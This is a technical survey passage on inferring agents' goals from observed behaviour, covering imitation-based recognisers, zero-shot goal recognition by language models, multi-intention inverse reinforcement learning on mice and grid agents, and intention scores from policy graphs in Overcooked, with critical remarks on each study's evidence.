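GRAIL learns one policy per goal from demonstrations by the kind of agent it will later observe. The simplest version uses behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Another, based on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy in a simulator until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. A third uses adversarial IRL but discards the learned reward. For a new trajectory, GRAIL scores each goal by the average squared difference between its policy's predicted actions and the observed ones, then picks the goal with the lowest score. The scores rank the goals but aren't likelihoods, so they don't give each goal's probability.

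Elhadad and colleagues reproduced the shopping example on a small grid with two goals. With 20 to 40% of the path visible, all versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time. GRAQL had F-scores of 0.3 to 0.5, no better than chance. They also tested agents that took the shortest path and agents that kept turning round on the spot before moving on. With six candidate goals, the average F-scores were:

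| Agent | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Efficient | 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Efficient | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| With needless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| With needless turns | 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| With needless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

GRAQL did better when there were fewer goals and the agent was efficient. With two goals and 10% of an efficient path visible, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.73 for cloning and 0.71 for GAIL. Standard deviations across runs reached about 0.3 for GRAQL and cloning, so only the larger gaps are convincing.

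These experiments favour GRAIL because the test agents had exactly the same artificial habits as the demonstrators. They show how much it helps to know an agent's habits, but are weaker evidence of how well GRAIL would work on an agent whose habits it hadn't learned. Cloning needed only seven demonstrations per goal and about five seconds of training, compared with about 300 seconds for GRAQL. But someone has to know the goal behind every demonstration, and for a wild animal or a secretive person, that may be what the observer is trying to find out.

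### Language models as recognisers

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people do and why, so they might recognise goals without training for that specific task. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on planning puzzles. Each prompt contained the puzzle's rules and starting state, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. The models had to assign the goals scores that added up to 1.

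The comparison was with a method that uses landmarks, actions that every plan for a given goal has to include. It computes the landmarks for each goal in advance, then favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions. The figures are the percentages of problems in which the true goal was among those tied for the top score, with about 14 candidates on average:

| Share of actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
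| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 | 3 |
| 30% | 59 | 69 | 37 | 32 | 7 |
| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 | 7 |
| 70% | 87 | 86 | 55 | 38 | 21 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 | 25 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model with downloadable weights, appears to beat the landmark method when few actions are visible, but with 10% of actions visible it named almost five goals per problem, while the landmark method named 1.3. If the credit for each correct answer is divided by the number of goals named, GPT-OSS-20B scores 28% and the landmark method 39%. With every action visible, GPT-OSS-20B scores slightly higher on this measure, at 94% to 89%.

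GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general expectations about the puzzles and failed to combine the evidence. GPT-4o's written explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal included a certain block, when several did.

The set-up explains some of the failures. The prompt didn't include the fact that actions might be missing from the record, so some models detected that the listed actions couldn't follow one another and gave up or spread their scores evenly. Qwen often returned nothing. The models also had to write their scores before their explanations. GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200. The smaller model may therefore have done better mainly because it worked through the problem before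 answering. GPT-5.4 was the newest model in the test, so the results don't show what later models can do.

### Goals that are not on the list

All these recognisers choose from a fixed list of candidate goals. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) defines the problem so that the agent's true goal is among the candidates. Elhadad and colleagues name this restriction as the first limitation of GRAIL. Intention scores on policy graphs also depend on a list of proposed desires.

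An observer can become overconfident when its list of candidate goals is incomplete. With p = 0.8, one road trip raises the probability of the market goal to 92%. Suppose there is also a charging point beside the road, and the observer adds it as a third goal with the same prior and the same value of 3. The market and the charging point then get 48% each, and the depot gets 4%. The market goal reached 92% largely because the charging point was missing from the list. Checking for behaviour that no candidate explains wouldn't have exposed the omission, because the market goal predicts the road trip almost perfectly.

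One response is to group agents without naming their goals. In *Recognition of Agents Based on Observation of Their Sequential Behavior*, Qiao and Beling (2013) use IRL to recover a reward function for each agent, then group agents with similar rewards. They simulated 400 agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Half followed one pattern of movement and half another, with random variation between individuals. The observer saw only six steps of each journey, too few for most agents to reach a destination.

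Scores for how well the groups matched the true patterns ranged from 0, for no relation, to 1, for a perfect match. With 16 short journeys per agent, grouping by recovered rewards scored 0.78, while grouping by raw records of states and actions scored below 0.02. The choice of IRL algorithm made a large difference, as grouping by rewards recovered with another algorithm also scored below 0.02. With only four journeys per agent, every method scored below 0.01. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so comparing agents by their recovered rewards is useful only if the algorithm picks similar rewards for similar agents.

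The approach also worked when the model of the agents was wrong. In a simulated hiring task, some agents followed rules of thumb that no policy in the assumed MDP could reproduce, such as hiring the next front-runner after a set number of earlier ones. The recovered rewards still usually separated variants of a rule better than the raw records did, especially with few observations. But the groups have no labels, so an observer could learn that two robots have the same goal without learning what that goal is.

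Another approach is to let the list of goals change. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, divide the task into learning about the environment, adapting to a new set of goals, and recognising goals from new observations. The recogniser can return to the second stage whenever the goals change. They provide shared software and test problems with three to nine goals active at a time. They say that GRAQL can't practically adapt to new goals, because it would have to train a new table for each one, but that several newer methods can.

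A learned transition model makes it easier to add the charging point as a possible goal. Once the observer has estimated p, adding it takes one more calculation, while an observer with one learned policy per goal needs new practice runs or demonstrations. In either case, someone has to think of the charging point first.

A list of goals can also be too short in another sense, because agents with the same goal may differ in what they can do, what they like and what they know. Mantik and colleagues extend goal recognition to these attributes by learning action values for every combination. In their first experiment, an agent collects one of two gems, and each gem has a short path past monsters and a longer, safe one. A weak agent gets past the monsters half the time and a strong one about 90% of the time. The table gives the average probability of the true goal over 1,000 runs, adding up the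 figures for both abilities where the recogniser considered both:

| Agent | Recogniser assumes weak | Recogniser assumes strong | Recogniser infers ability too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Strong | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

A recogniser that assumes the wrong ability favours the wrong gem. This is the same kind of error as using the wrong p for the bridge, but here it is large enough to reverse the conclusion. Mantik and colleagues report that inferring ability as well fixes the problem, since the most probable combination of goal and ability is then correct for both agents. For the strong agent, however, the two gems are equally probable when their probabilities are summed over the abilities, so inferring ability keeps the observer from being confidently wrong but doesn't always identify the goal.

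Mantik and colleagues also tested whether the recogniser could infer an agent's preferences and beliefs in a game about gathering materials and making things. It identified a strong preference for one of two items within about 30 steps, but needed about 50 for a weak one, because an agent with a mild preference also fetches its favourite first. It detected when an agent was unable to distinguish wood from grass, but then assigned too high a probability to one of the two being valuable, although the agent's behaviour should have contained no evidence of which it was. The researchers attribute this error to accidental differences between the trained policies.

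Every added attribute multiplies the number of policies to learn. To avoid this, Mantik and colleagues trained a single network that takes the strength of the agent's preference as an input, so it also covers strengths between any listed values. It distinguished all the preferences they tried in agents that used the same network. It was less exact for agents trained separately, but the true preference still ranked among the top three of nine candidates.

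## Agents that change goals during a task

A thirsty mouse in a maze may run to a water spout, drink, wander through the passages and then go home. Single-reward IRL still fits a reward function to this behaviour, but the function blends the mouse's goals and doesn't describe any one of them.

Suppose the robot at the junction made its 30 bridge trips first and its ten road trips last. That order suggests it wanted the depot for 30 runs and then the market for ten. If the current goal is worth 3 and the other place 0, with σ = 1, the robot takes the bridge on 92% of runs while it wants the depot and on 5% while it wants the market. Single-reward IRL ignores the order of the runs, so it infers a mild preference for the bridge and predicts 75% bridge use throughout, which is wrong for both periods.

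### A hidden goal that can switch

The usual remedy is to give the agent K reward functions and a hidden goal index z_t, which picks out the one it is acting on at step t. Early versions allowed one goal per trajectory. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, let the goal change at any step. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), assumes that the goals form a Markov chain, so the next goal depends only on the present one. Let Π_i be the probability of starting with goal i, and Λ_ij the probability of moving from goal i to goal j. Leaving out the world's responses, which are the same for every goal, the probability of a trajectory together with a sequence of goals is:

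$$\Pi_{z_0}\,\pi_{z_0}(a_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t\ge1}\Lambda_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If the robot keeps its goal from one run to the next with probability 0.95, then a depot goal for 30 runs followed by a market goal for ten makes its choices nearly a million times as probable as the best single reward does. If the road trips had instead come once every four runs, the single reward would have fitted better than these two goals.

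The observer knows neither the goals nor the rewards, so HIQL estimates them in turn by expectation-maximisation:

1. Guess the rewards, Π and Λ, and compute a softmax policy for each goal.
2. In the expectation step, compute the probability of each goal at each time step, given the whole trajectory.
3. In the maximisation step, re-estimate Π and Λ from those probabilities, and solve one IRL problem per goal.
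4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

The expectation step combines two passes. The forward pass computes α_t(i), the probability of the actions up to step t and of having goal i at that step. The backward pass computes β_t(i), the probability of the later actions if the agent has goal i at step t. The probability of goal i is then:

$$P(z_t=i\mid\tau)=\frac{\alpha_t(i)\,\beta_t(i)}{\sum_j\alpha_t(j)\,\beta_t(j)}$$

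If the only observed run is a road trip, the probability that the robot's goal was the market is 92%. If the robot took the bridge on the run before, the probability drops to 54%. Taking the road again on the next run raises it to 90%, while returning to the bridge lowers it to 11%, because one odd choice is more likely than two changes of goal.

In the maximisation step, the new Λ_ij is the expected number of moves from goal i to goal j, divided by the expected number of steps spent in goal i. To update a goal's reward, HIQL samples the recorded steps, including each with the probability that it belongs to that goal. It then runs an IRL method that, like Hotz and Miller's, recovers the rewards from the choice frequencies by solving linear equations.

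Each of these K problems has the same ambiguities as single-reward IRL. HIQL also computes each goal's action values as if that goal would never change, so a modelled mouse that has just drunk does not plan for becoming thirsty again. Expectation-maximisation can converge on a poor solution, so Zhu and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points and kept the run that best predicted the test data. This biases their test scores somewhat upward.

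The observer still has to choose K, the number of goals. Extra goals never make the best fit to the training data worse, so Zhu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. In one of their experiments, two and three goals both still looked reasonable under this criterion, and they chose three because the result made more biological sense. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers the number of modes but allows only one mode per trajectory. Its modes can also be different strategies for the same task.

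### Abrupt switches or gradual drift

Zhu and colleagues compared HIQL with dynamic IRL (DIRL), which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow published in 2022. In DIRL, the reward is a weighted sum of a few maps of the environment, and the weights drift smoothly over time.

In the first comparison, a simulated agent on a 5-by-5 grid set out for the far corner but sometimes gave up and headed back to the start. It had a 30% chance of switching goals each time it hit a barrier, and a 50% chance of giving up after eight steps. With two goals and enough of the 1,024 trajectories, HIQL predicted held-out moves almost as well as the agent's true policy did, while a second goal helped DIRL only a little. HIQL's estimates of when the agent had given up were accurate, while DIRL's were too high early on and too low after the eighth step.

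DIRL recovered the value of each square more accurately than HIQL for the first goal, with an error of 2.97 at its best setting against HIQL's 5.58, but it did poorly on the second. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only one goal, HIQL's solution was a mixture of the two goals, closer to the first. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which is equivalent to DIRL with one goal, produced a solution unlike either goal.

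HIQL also beat DIRL when each had only one goal, so part of its advantage comes from its underlying IRL method rather than from how it handles goal switching. The simulated agent also switched goals abruptly, which suits HIQL.

The second comparison used real mice. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, let mice roam a branching maze, which the IRL studies represent as 127 nodes. Ten of the mice were short of water and ten were not, and each group had seven hours in the dark. A mouse made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour and learned the correct route to the reward after only about ten rewards.

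For both groups, the Bayesian information criterion favoured a model with two goals. Zhu and colleagues call the thirsty group's goals "thirsty", under which the mice went straight to the water, and "tired", under which they returned to the entrance and stayed there. The "thirsty" goal was more probable early in a trajectory and the "tired" goal later. The other group's goals were "exploring" and "tired". HIQL predicted held-out moves better than DIRL in both groups, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that abrupt switches describe natural decisions better than smooth change.

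That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the two methods again differed in more than how they treat changes in goals. The trajectories were also only about 20 steps long, and Ashwood and colleagues had used a clustering algorithm to align them and reduce their variability.

More recent methods model goals that switch or drift. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers rewards with continuously varying weights from the behaviour of mice in a maze. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that handles both switching and drift. Mice catching crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial, while the rewards of mice in a labyrinth changed as the mice learned it.

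### Letting the context assign the goal

A Markov chain of goals has no memory beyond the present goal. It gives an agent the same chance of giving up after the fifth barrier as after the first. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the chain with a small recurrent network, which reads the trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary. At each step the network turns its summary into a weight f_t(k) for each goal k. The method, PRISM, combines these weights with how well each goal explains the action:

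$$P(z_t=k\mid\tau)=\frac{f_t(k)\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_t(j)\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The network's summary replaces the chain, so there is no backward pass. The maximisation step trains the network to reproduce these probabilities and then solves one IRL problem per goal, as in HIQL.

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a grid where the agent's frustration built up. After c barriers, its chance of switching goals was 0.15c, up to a limit of 0.9. PRISM predicted held-out moves best, with HIQL close behind. The errors in the recovered values were:

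| Method | Heading for the corner | Giving up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One reward, same IRL method | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The single reward was the most accurate for the main goal and the least accurate for the other, so it was heavily biased towards whatever the agent did most.

Sheng and colleagues compared PRISM with SWIRL on 238 mouse trajectories through a labyrinth, each 500 steps long. SWIRL was introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In SWIRL, the chance of switching goals depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. Both methods found three goals: water, home and exploring. PRISM's average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65 and SWIRL's was −0.73, which means PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability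 of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

However, the input to PRISM's network at each step includes the action that the model is about to score, so the score is not a pure forecast. If a robot chose between bridge and road by tossing a coin, no forecast could average better than −0.69 per run. But a network whose input included the choice could select the depot goal for every bridge trip and the market goal for every road trip, and score −0.07. More goals give the network more ways to do this, which may partly explain why PRISM's labyrinth score kept rising, from −0.87 with one goal to −0.52 with six. The comparison with SWIRL may therefore make PRISM look better than it is.

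### When the observer knows the possible intents

In some settings the observer can list the possible intents in advance. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) uses such a list to imitate experts who do the same task in different ways. It learns a policy for each intent and a model of how the expert moves from one intent to the next, given the state. Its expectation step finds the single most probable sequence of intents for each demonstration. The maximisation step then solves two imitation problems, one to learn which action the expert takes given the state and the current intent, and one to learn which intent the expert chooses given the state and the previous intent.

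The table compares IDIL with a leading method that learns one policy and no intents. IDIL was given the true intents for 20% of the demonstrations, which it needed to match its learned intents to the true ones.

| Task | Expert's reward | One policy | IDIL | Intents identified correctly | By guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit 3 landmarks in any order | 22.3 | 6.1 | 22.3 | 93% | 33% |
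| Visit 5 landmarks in any order | 40.1 | −10.9 | 32.8 | 83% | 20% |
| Load boxes alone | −46.8 | −45.7 | −46.0 | 62% | 25% |
| Load boxes with a robot teammate | −67.6 | −65.6 | −68.2 | 60% | 20% |

Only the last task used human demonstrators, and on that task the single policy earned as much reward as IDIL. Good performance on a task is therefore no evidence that a model has learned the demonstrators' intents. IDIL's advantage on the landmark task may be partly due to the state, which included the agent's position but not which landmarks it had already visited. Seo and Unhelkar say IDIL's main limitation is that it needs a finite, known set of intents.

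### Withholding judgement

Petković, Marković and Petrović (2018), in *Human Intention Recognition in Flexible Robotized Warehouses based on Markov Decision Processes*, give the observer a simple way to avoid committing itself. Their simulated warehouse worker has three possible destinations, and the model adds two more hidden states, "unknown goal" and "irrational agent". The probabilities of moving between them at each step are:

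| From | Same state | Each listed goal | Unknown goal | Irrational agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A listed goal | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Unknown goal | 0.65 | 0.10 | – | 0.05 |
| Irrational agent | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | – |

In this model, a worker can't switch from one goal to another without a period of doubt in between. For each goal, the observer scores every action from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best. If no goal averages above 0.5 over the last three actions, the observer starts to give more weight to the "irrational" state.

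In the simulation that Petković and colleagues describe, the worker first makes several moves that fit only the southern goal, and the probability of that goal rises steeply. At step 13 the worker turns east. The probability of the southern goal drops sharply, and "unknown goal" is briefly more probable than the eastern goal. By step 18 the probability of the eastern goal has reached about 0.85. Later the worker turns into a dead end, and the probability of "irrational agent" rises to nearly 1.

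The model cannot distinguish an irrational worker from one heading for a place that isn't on the list of goals. It also would not detect an unlisted goal in the same direction as a listed one, such as the charging point beside the robot's road. Petković and colleagues set the probabilities by experiment and present no tests on real workers.

### One goal with a richer state

The robot could move from the bridge to the road without changing its goal. Suppose it always values the depot at 9 and the market at 4.8, but its battery runs low after run 30, and on a low battery it gets across the bridge only one time in five. The bridge's advantage is then 0.8 × 9 − 4.8 = 2.4 before the battery runs low and 0.2 × 9 − 4.8 = −3 afterwards. These are the same advantages as under the depot goal and the market goal, so the robot still takes the bridge on 92% of runs at first and on 5% later. The outcomes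 hardly help the observer tell the two explanations apart, because a robot with a low battery almost never tries the bridge.

Any model in which the agent switches goals can be rewritten as a model with one fixed goal. The observer makes the goal index z part of the state, alongside the agent's position, and uses the single reward log π_z(a|s). With σ = 1, this reward reproduces each goal's policy exactly, just as log π(a|s) does for an agent with one policy. For example, a switch from "thirsty" to "tired" can also be described as a change in the agent's body while its goal stays the same.

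It is quite plausible that the mice followed one plan and remembered having drunk, rather than changing goals. The labyrinth's spout gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so even a mouse that wanted only water had a reason to leave and come back later. The pattern that Zhu and colleagues found, in which the mice went first to the water and then to the entrance, also fits this explanation. The same question applies to PRISM, which identified approaching, grasping, carrying and idling in recordings of people steering a robot arm. The first three are steps in the single task of moving an object.

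Some researchers build on the one-goal account. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer a reward machine from behaviour. A reward machine is a single reward function with a small memory of what has happened so far, which determines what is rewarded next. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* likewise points out that reinforcement learning can accommodate models in which an animal's next action depends on its last one, if the state includes previous actions.

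Testing a model's predictions on held-out data can show that the model is too simple. Ke and colleagues found that a model with a single reward gave the worst predictions of the labyrinth mice's behaviour. Letting switches between goals depend on location improved the predictions, as did adding a memory of the previous location. A memory of three or four locations improved them further but hardly changed where the model divided the trajectories into goals. In an empty arena, adding memory made the predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because their data preparation merged repeated actions, which made the time steps uneven.

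The model that predicts behaviour best isn't necessarily the true one, because a more complex model can predict worse for lack of data. Zhu and colleagues studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. Among models with a single goal, one with a memory of three trials predicted best. Adding more goals then improved the predictions substantially. This supports goal switching, but a mouse with one goal and a longer memory might have produced the same data. Longer memories are hard to test because three trials of choices and results already make 64 states and five make 1,024, with only about 5,600 trials to learn from.

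No amount of held-out data can distinguish two accounts that give every action the same probability. Jha and colleagues also used their models to simulate long stretches of behaviour, which reproduced key features of the animals' performance. This is a harder test than predicting the next action, but equivalent accounts would do equally well on it.

Measurements from inside the animal could help. In the empty arena, Ke and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with recorded levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The correlations gave modest support at best. They were 0.48 and 0.40 for two of the five modes and between 0.04 and 0.27 for the other three.

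Changing the suspected hidden state would be a more decisive test. If someone recharges the robot during its ten road trips, the one-goal account predicts 92% bridge use and the two-goal account still predicts 5%, so a single bridge trip would favour the one-goal account by about 19 to 1. If an experimenter lengthens the mice's 90-second wait, a mouse that keeps track of the spout should start coming back later, whereas a chain of goals fitted to the old data predicts no change.

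## Explaining behaviour with policy graphs and intentions

Many methods for explaining software agents only list facts about the present state. A cook who explained a pot of water on the hob this way might say "The pot was full and the hob was free", which may be true but leaves out the purpose. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining behaviour in terms of goals when an observer can only watch the agent from outside. The observer counts what the agent does, proposes some outcomes it might want, and calculates how likely its usual behaviour is to bring them about. The method doesn't recover a reward function or solve a decision problem.

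### Turning recordings into a graph

The observer first records the agent in as much detail as possible. The next step is to write a discretiser, a program that replaces each raw state with a short list of human-readable facts called predicates, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty". All raw states with the same predicates become one node of the policy graph. For each node s, the observer counts how often each combination of action a and next node s' followed:

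$$\hat P(s',a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s)}$$

Each edge's probability is the product of P(a|s), the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and P(s'|s,a), the probability that this action leads to state s'. The delivery robot's 40 runs give the junction three edges: bridge to depot (24/40 = 0.60), bridge to ditch (0.15) and road to market (0.25). The observer also stores P(s), the share of all recorded states that belong to each node.

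The main tests of the method use Overcooked, a video game in which two agents share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it. The simplest discretiser records what the agent is holding, the stage of each pot, and which move would bring the agent closer to each kind of item. Using directions such as "the nearest onion is to the left" instead of exact positions greatly reduces the number of nodes.

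*Intention-aware policy graphs* recommends a discretiser that produces few enough nodes for new observations to match old ones, uses terms its readers understand, and can express the outcomes they care about. These aims conflict because each added predicate splits the recordings among more nodes and makes every frequency less certain. If the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, the observer can use the frequencies of the known node with the fewest differing predicates, although this is less reliable.

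Programs can also group the states. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) grouped states that were interchangeable under the agent's policy and drew the moves between the groups as a graph. This saves work, but the boundary a program chooses between, say, "high" and "low" sugar may mean nothing to the person who wants an explanation.

### Why low entropy is a poor guide

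An observer with several discretisers has to choose between them. One obvious measure is how well the predicates determine the agent's next action, which the average action entropy expresses in bits:

$$H_a=-\sum_s P(s)\sum_a P(a\mid s)\log_2 P(a\mid s)$$

An entropy of zero means that each node has only one possible action. Lower entropy does not always mean a better discretiser, and *Intention-aware policy graphs* gives an example where the worse discretiser has the lower entropy.

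An agent at a traffic light can go up, down, left or right. Going up earns a reward on green and a penalty on red, and nothing else affects the reward. The light is red 50% of the time, yellow 45% and green 5%, whatever the agent does. The agent follows an optimal policy, always going up on green and left on yellow, and picking at random between left, down and right on red.

Suppose one discretiser only distinguishes green from the other two colours, and another only distinguishes red. With the first, the graph shows that the agent goes up on green and never otherwise, which is all that matters. With the second, yellow and green share a node in which the agent goes up 10% of the time, so the graph hides the agent's one skill. However, the second discretiser scores better, with a lower average action entropy of 1.03 bits against 1.22 for the first. (The published figures of 0.71 and 0.89 are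 on a different scale but give the same ranking.) This is because it isolates the random choices on red, which are common and harmless, while merging green with yellow affects only a rare state.

A more direct test is to build a surrogate, an agent that chooses its actions at random with the frequencies in the graph. If it does much worse than the original, the predicates omit information the original was using. In one Overcooked kitchen, a counter separates the two agents, so they have to pass items across it. An imitation of human players, paired with an agent trained to work with it, scored 108 points on average. When a surrogate built with the simplest discretiser replaced the trained agent, the average fell to zero. Adding a predicate for what the partner was holding didn't help, but adding one for where the partner was standing restored the full score.

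The surrogate test requires access to the environment, which an observer of someone else's robot may not have. A surrogate can also score higher than the original, which probably means the graph has captured a different policy. Neither test uses information about what the agent is trying to do, so the observer has to supply that separately.

### Desires and intention scores

A desire d is an outcome the agent might want, defined by a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil it in any of those states. For the desire to deliver soup, S_d contains every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the delivery area, and a_d is the "interact" command. For the robot, S_d is the depot and a_d is unloading.

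A first check is to see how often the agent is in S_d and how often it then takes a_d. But most of an agent's time goes on getting into position, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues extend the desire backwards through the graph. The intention score I_d(s) is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire at some point after reaching s, if it goes on behaving as it did in the recordings:

$$I_d(s)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{a,s'}P(s',a\mid s)\,I_d(s') & \text{if } s\notin S_d\\[2ex] \displaystyle P(a_d\mid s)+\sum_{a\neq a_d}\sum_{s'}P(s',a\mid s)\,I_d(s') & \text{if } s\in S_d\end{cases}$$

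The second line leaves a_d out of the sum because the desire is already fulfilled once the agent takes a_d. Including it would give the expected number of times the agent fulfils the desire, which can exceed 1.

The robot always unloads at the depot, so the depot's score is 1. The ditch and the market score 0. At the junction, the robot takes the bridge with probability 0.75 and the bridge works with probability 0.8:

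$$I_{\text{depot}}(\text{junction})=0.75\times0.8\times1=0.6$$

A graph with loops contains infinitely many paths, so the algorithm works backwards from S_d. It starts by giving each state in S_d its probability of taking a_d. It then multiplies that amount by the probability of each step into the state, passes the result back to the state where the step began, and repeats the process with the amounts it has just passed back. Suppose the robot climbed out of the ditch and returned to the junction half the time. The junction would first receive 0.6, then another 0.045 for runs with one fall, then 0.0034 for runs with two falls, and so on, for a total score of 0.649. The algorithm stops passing an amount back once it falls below a limit, usually 0.0001.

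A score of 0.05 is too low to justify saying that an agent intends something, so the observer sets a commitment threshold C and attributes an intention only where I_d(s) is at least C. At a threshold of 0.5, the observer says that the robot at the junction intends to unload at the depot. At 0.7, the observer says so only once the robot has crossed the bridge. The threshold reflects how sceptical the observer is, and changing it doesn't affect the robot.

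Two figures summarise the effect of the threshold. One is the share of time during which the observer can attribute the intention, which measures how much of the behaviour the desire explains. The other is the average score over that time, which is the probability that an attributed intention will be fulfilled:

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s),\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s)\,I_d(s)}{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s)}$$

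The 40 runs contain 80 recorded states, of which 40 are the junction and 24 the depot:

| Threshold | Where the robot intends to unload | Coverage | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | junction and depot | 80% | 75% |
| 0.7 | depot only | 30% | 100% |

Raising the threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained. The observer can explain more behaviour by proposing more desires. To assess several desires together, the observer uses the highest score among them in each state.

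### Answering "what", "how" and "why"

To answer "What do you intend to do?", the observer lists every desire whose score in the present state reaches the threshold.

To answer "How do you plan to do it?", the algorithm moves from the present state to the successor with the highest score, and repeats this until the desire can be fulfilled. At the junction this gives "take the bridge, arrive at the depot, unload". The answer is optimistic because the algorithm ignores how likely each step is. If the road had led to the depot just once in a thousand trips, it would count as an equally good plan. A second version therefore draws random paths from the graph and records each one as a success, or as a failure if the score drops below the threshold on the way.

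"Why did you take this action?" requires a comparison. For an action a, the observer calculates how much it changes the score on average:

$$\Delta_d(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,I_d(s')-I_d(s)$$

For the bridge this is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so the observer can say that the robot took the bridge to unload at the depot. For the road it is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, so the depot doesn't explain the road trips. An action that lowers the score on average may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, so the observer also reports the chance that the score will rise and by how much. If no desire gives an acceptable reason, the action counts as unintentional relative to the list of desires. At a threshold of 0.7, the observer attributes no intention to the robot at the junction, so it can't explain either route.

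Because the score already assumes that the agent will behave as usual, its changes outside S_d always average zero over the agent's own choices. At the junction, 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0. A robot that always took the bridge would have a score of 0.8 there, and taking the bridge would not raise it on average. The algorithm would then describe the crossing as a gamble, although this robot is the more determined of the two.

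In an Overcooked example from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, an agent stands in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hand. Its score for delivering soup is only 0.505, just above their threshold of 0.5. The answer to "why interact with the pot?" is that doing so raises the score by 0.08. The answer to "how?" is to pick up the soup, go right, go down and deliver it. The researchers investigated the low score and found that the partner was near the plates and often took one too. With a plate in its hand and no soup to collect, the partner would stop cooking, and the agent often left the delivery to it.

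### Two cooks in a kitchen

Each graph in the Overcooked study came from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. The researchers proposed three kinds of desire: putting the first onion in a pot, adding further onions, and delivering soup. Only delivering soup scored points, so the agents would have learned any intention to cook as a means to that reward.

At a threshold of 0.5, the best result in *Intention-aware policy graphs* came from an agent in the divided kitchen that had learned with its partner by trial and error. The observer could attribute an intention to this agent 77% of the time, and those intentions had a 91% chance of being fulfilled. In a cramped kitchen with a single pot, one agent in each trained pair specialised in delivering soup. The observer could explain these agents' behaviour only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the rest.

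Coverage can be low because the list of desires is too short. In the divided kitchen, the agents who could reach neither the pots nor the delivery area had no attributed intentions, because the list included no desire to pass onions or plates across the counter. In another layout, an agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any listed desire, although its pair scored 102 points. Its partner was doing all the work, which could not be seen from the team's score alone.

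The 91% is calculated from the graph rather than from how often the recorded agent did what the observer expected. If the predicates omit something the agent responds to, the graph can join the start of one trajectory to the end of another, and the score then includes paths the agent would never follow. This seems a minor problem for the agent with 77% coverage, since its surrogate lost only 5% of the pair's points. But for the agent whose surrogate lost all 108 points, coverage and reliability were about the same with all four discretisers tried. Good intention figures therefore don't guarantee that the graph represents the agent correctly, and checking them against new recordings would be a stronger test.

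Plotting the scores over time can show where an explanation is missing. In one episode, the observer could not attribute any intention to an agent between steps 200 and 280. Both pots were full of finished soup, so the only useful action was to deliver it, which required a plate. The agent was waiting for its partner to pass one, but the partner kept putting onions on the counter instead.

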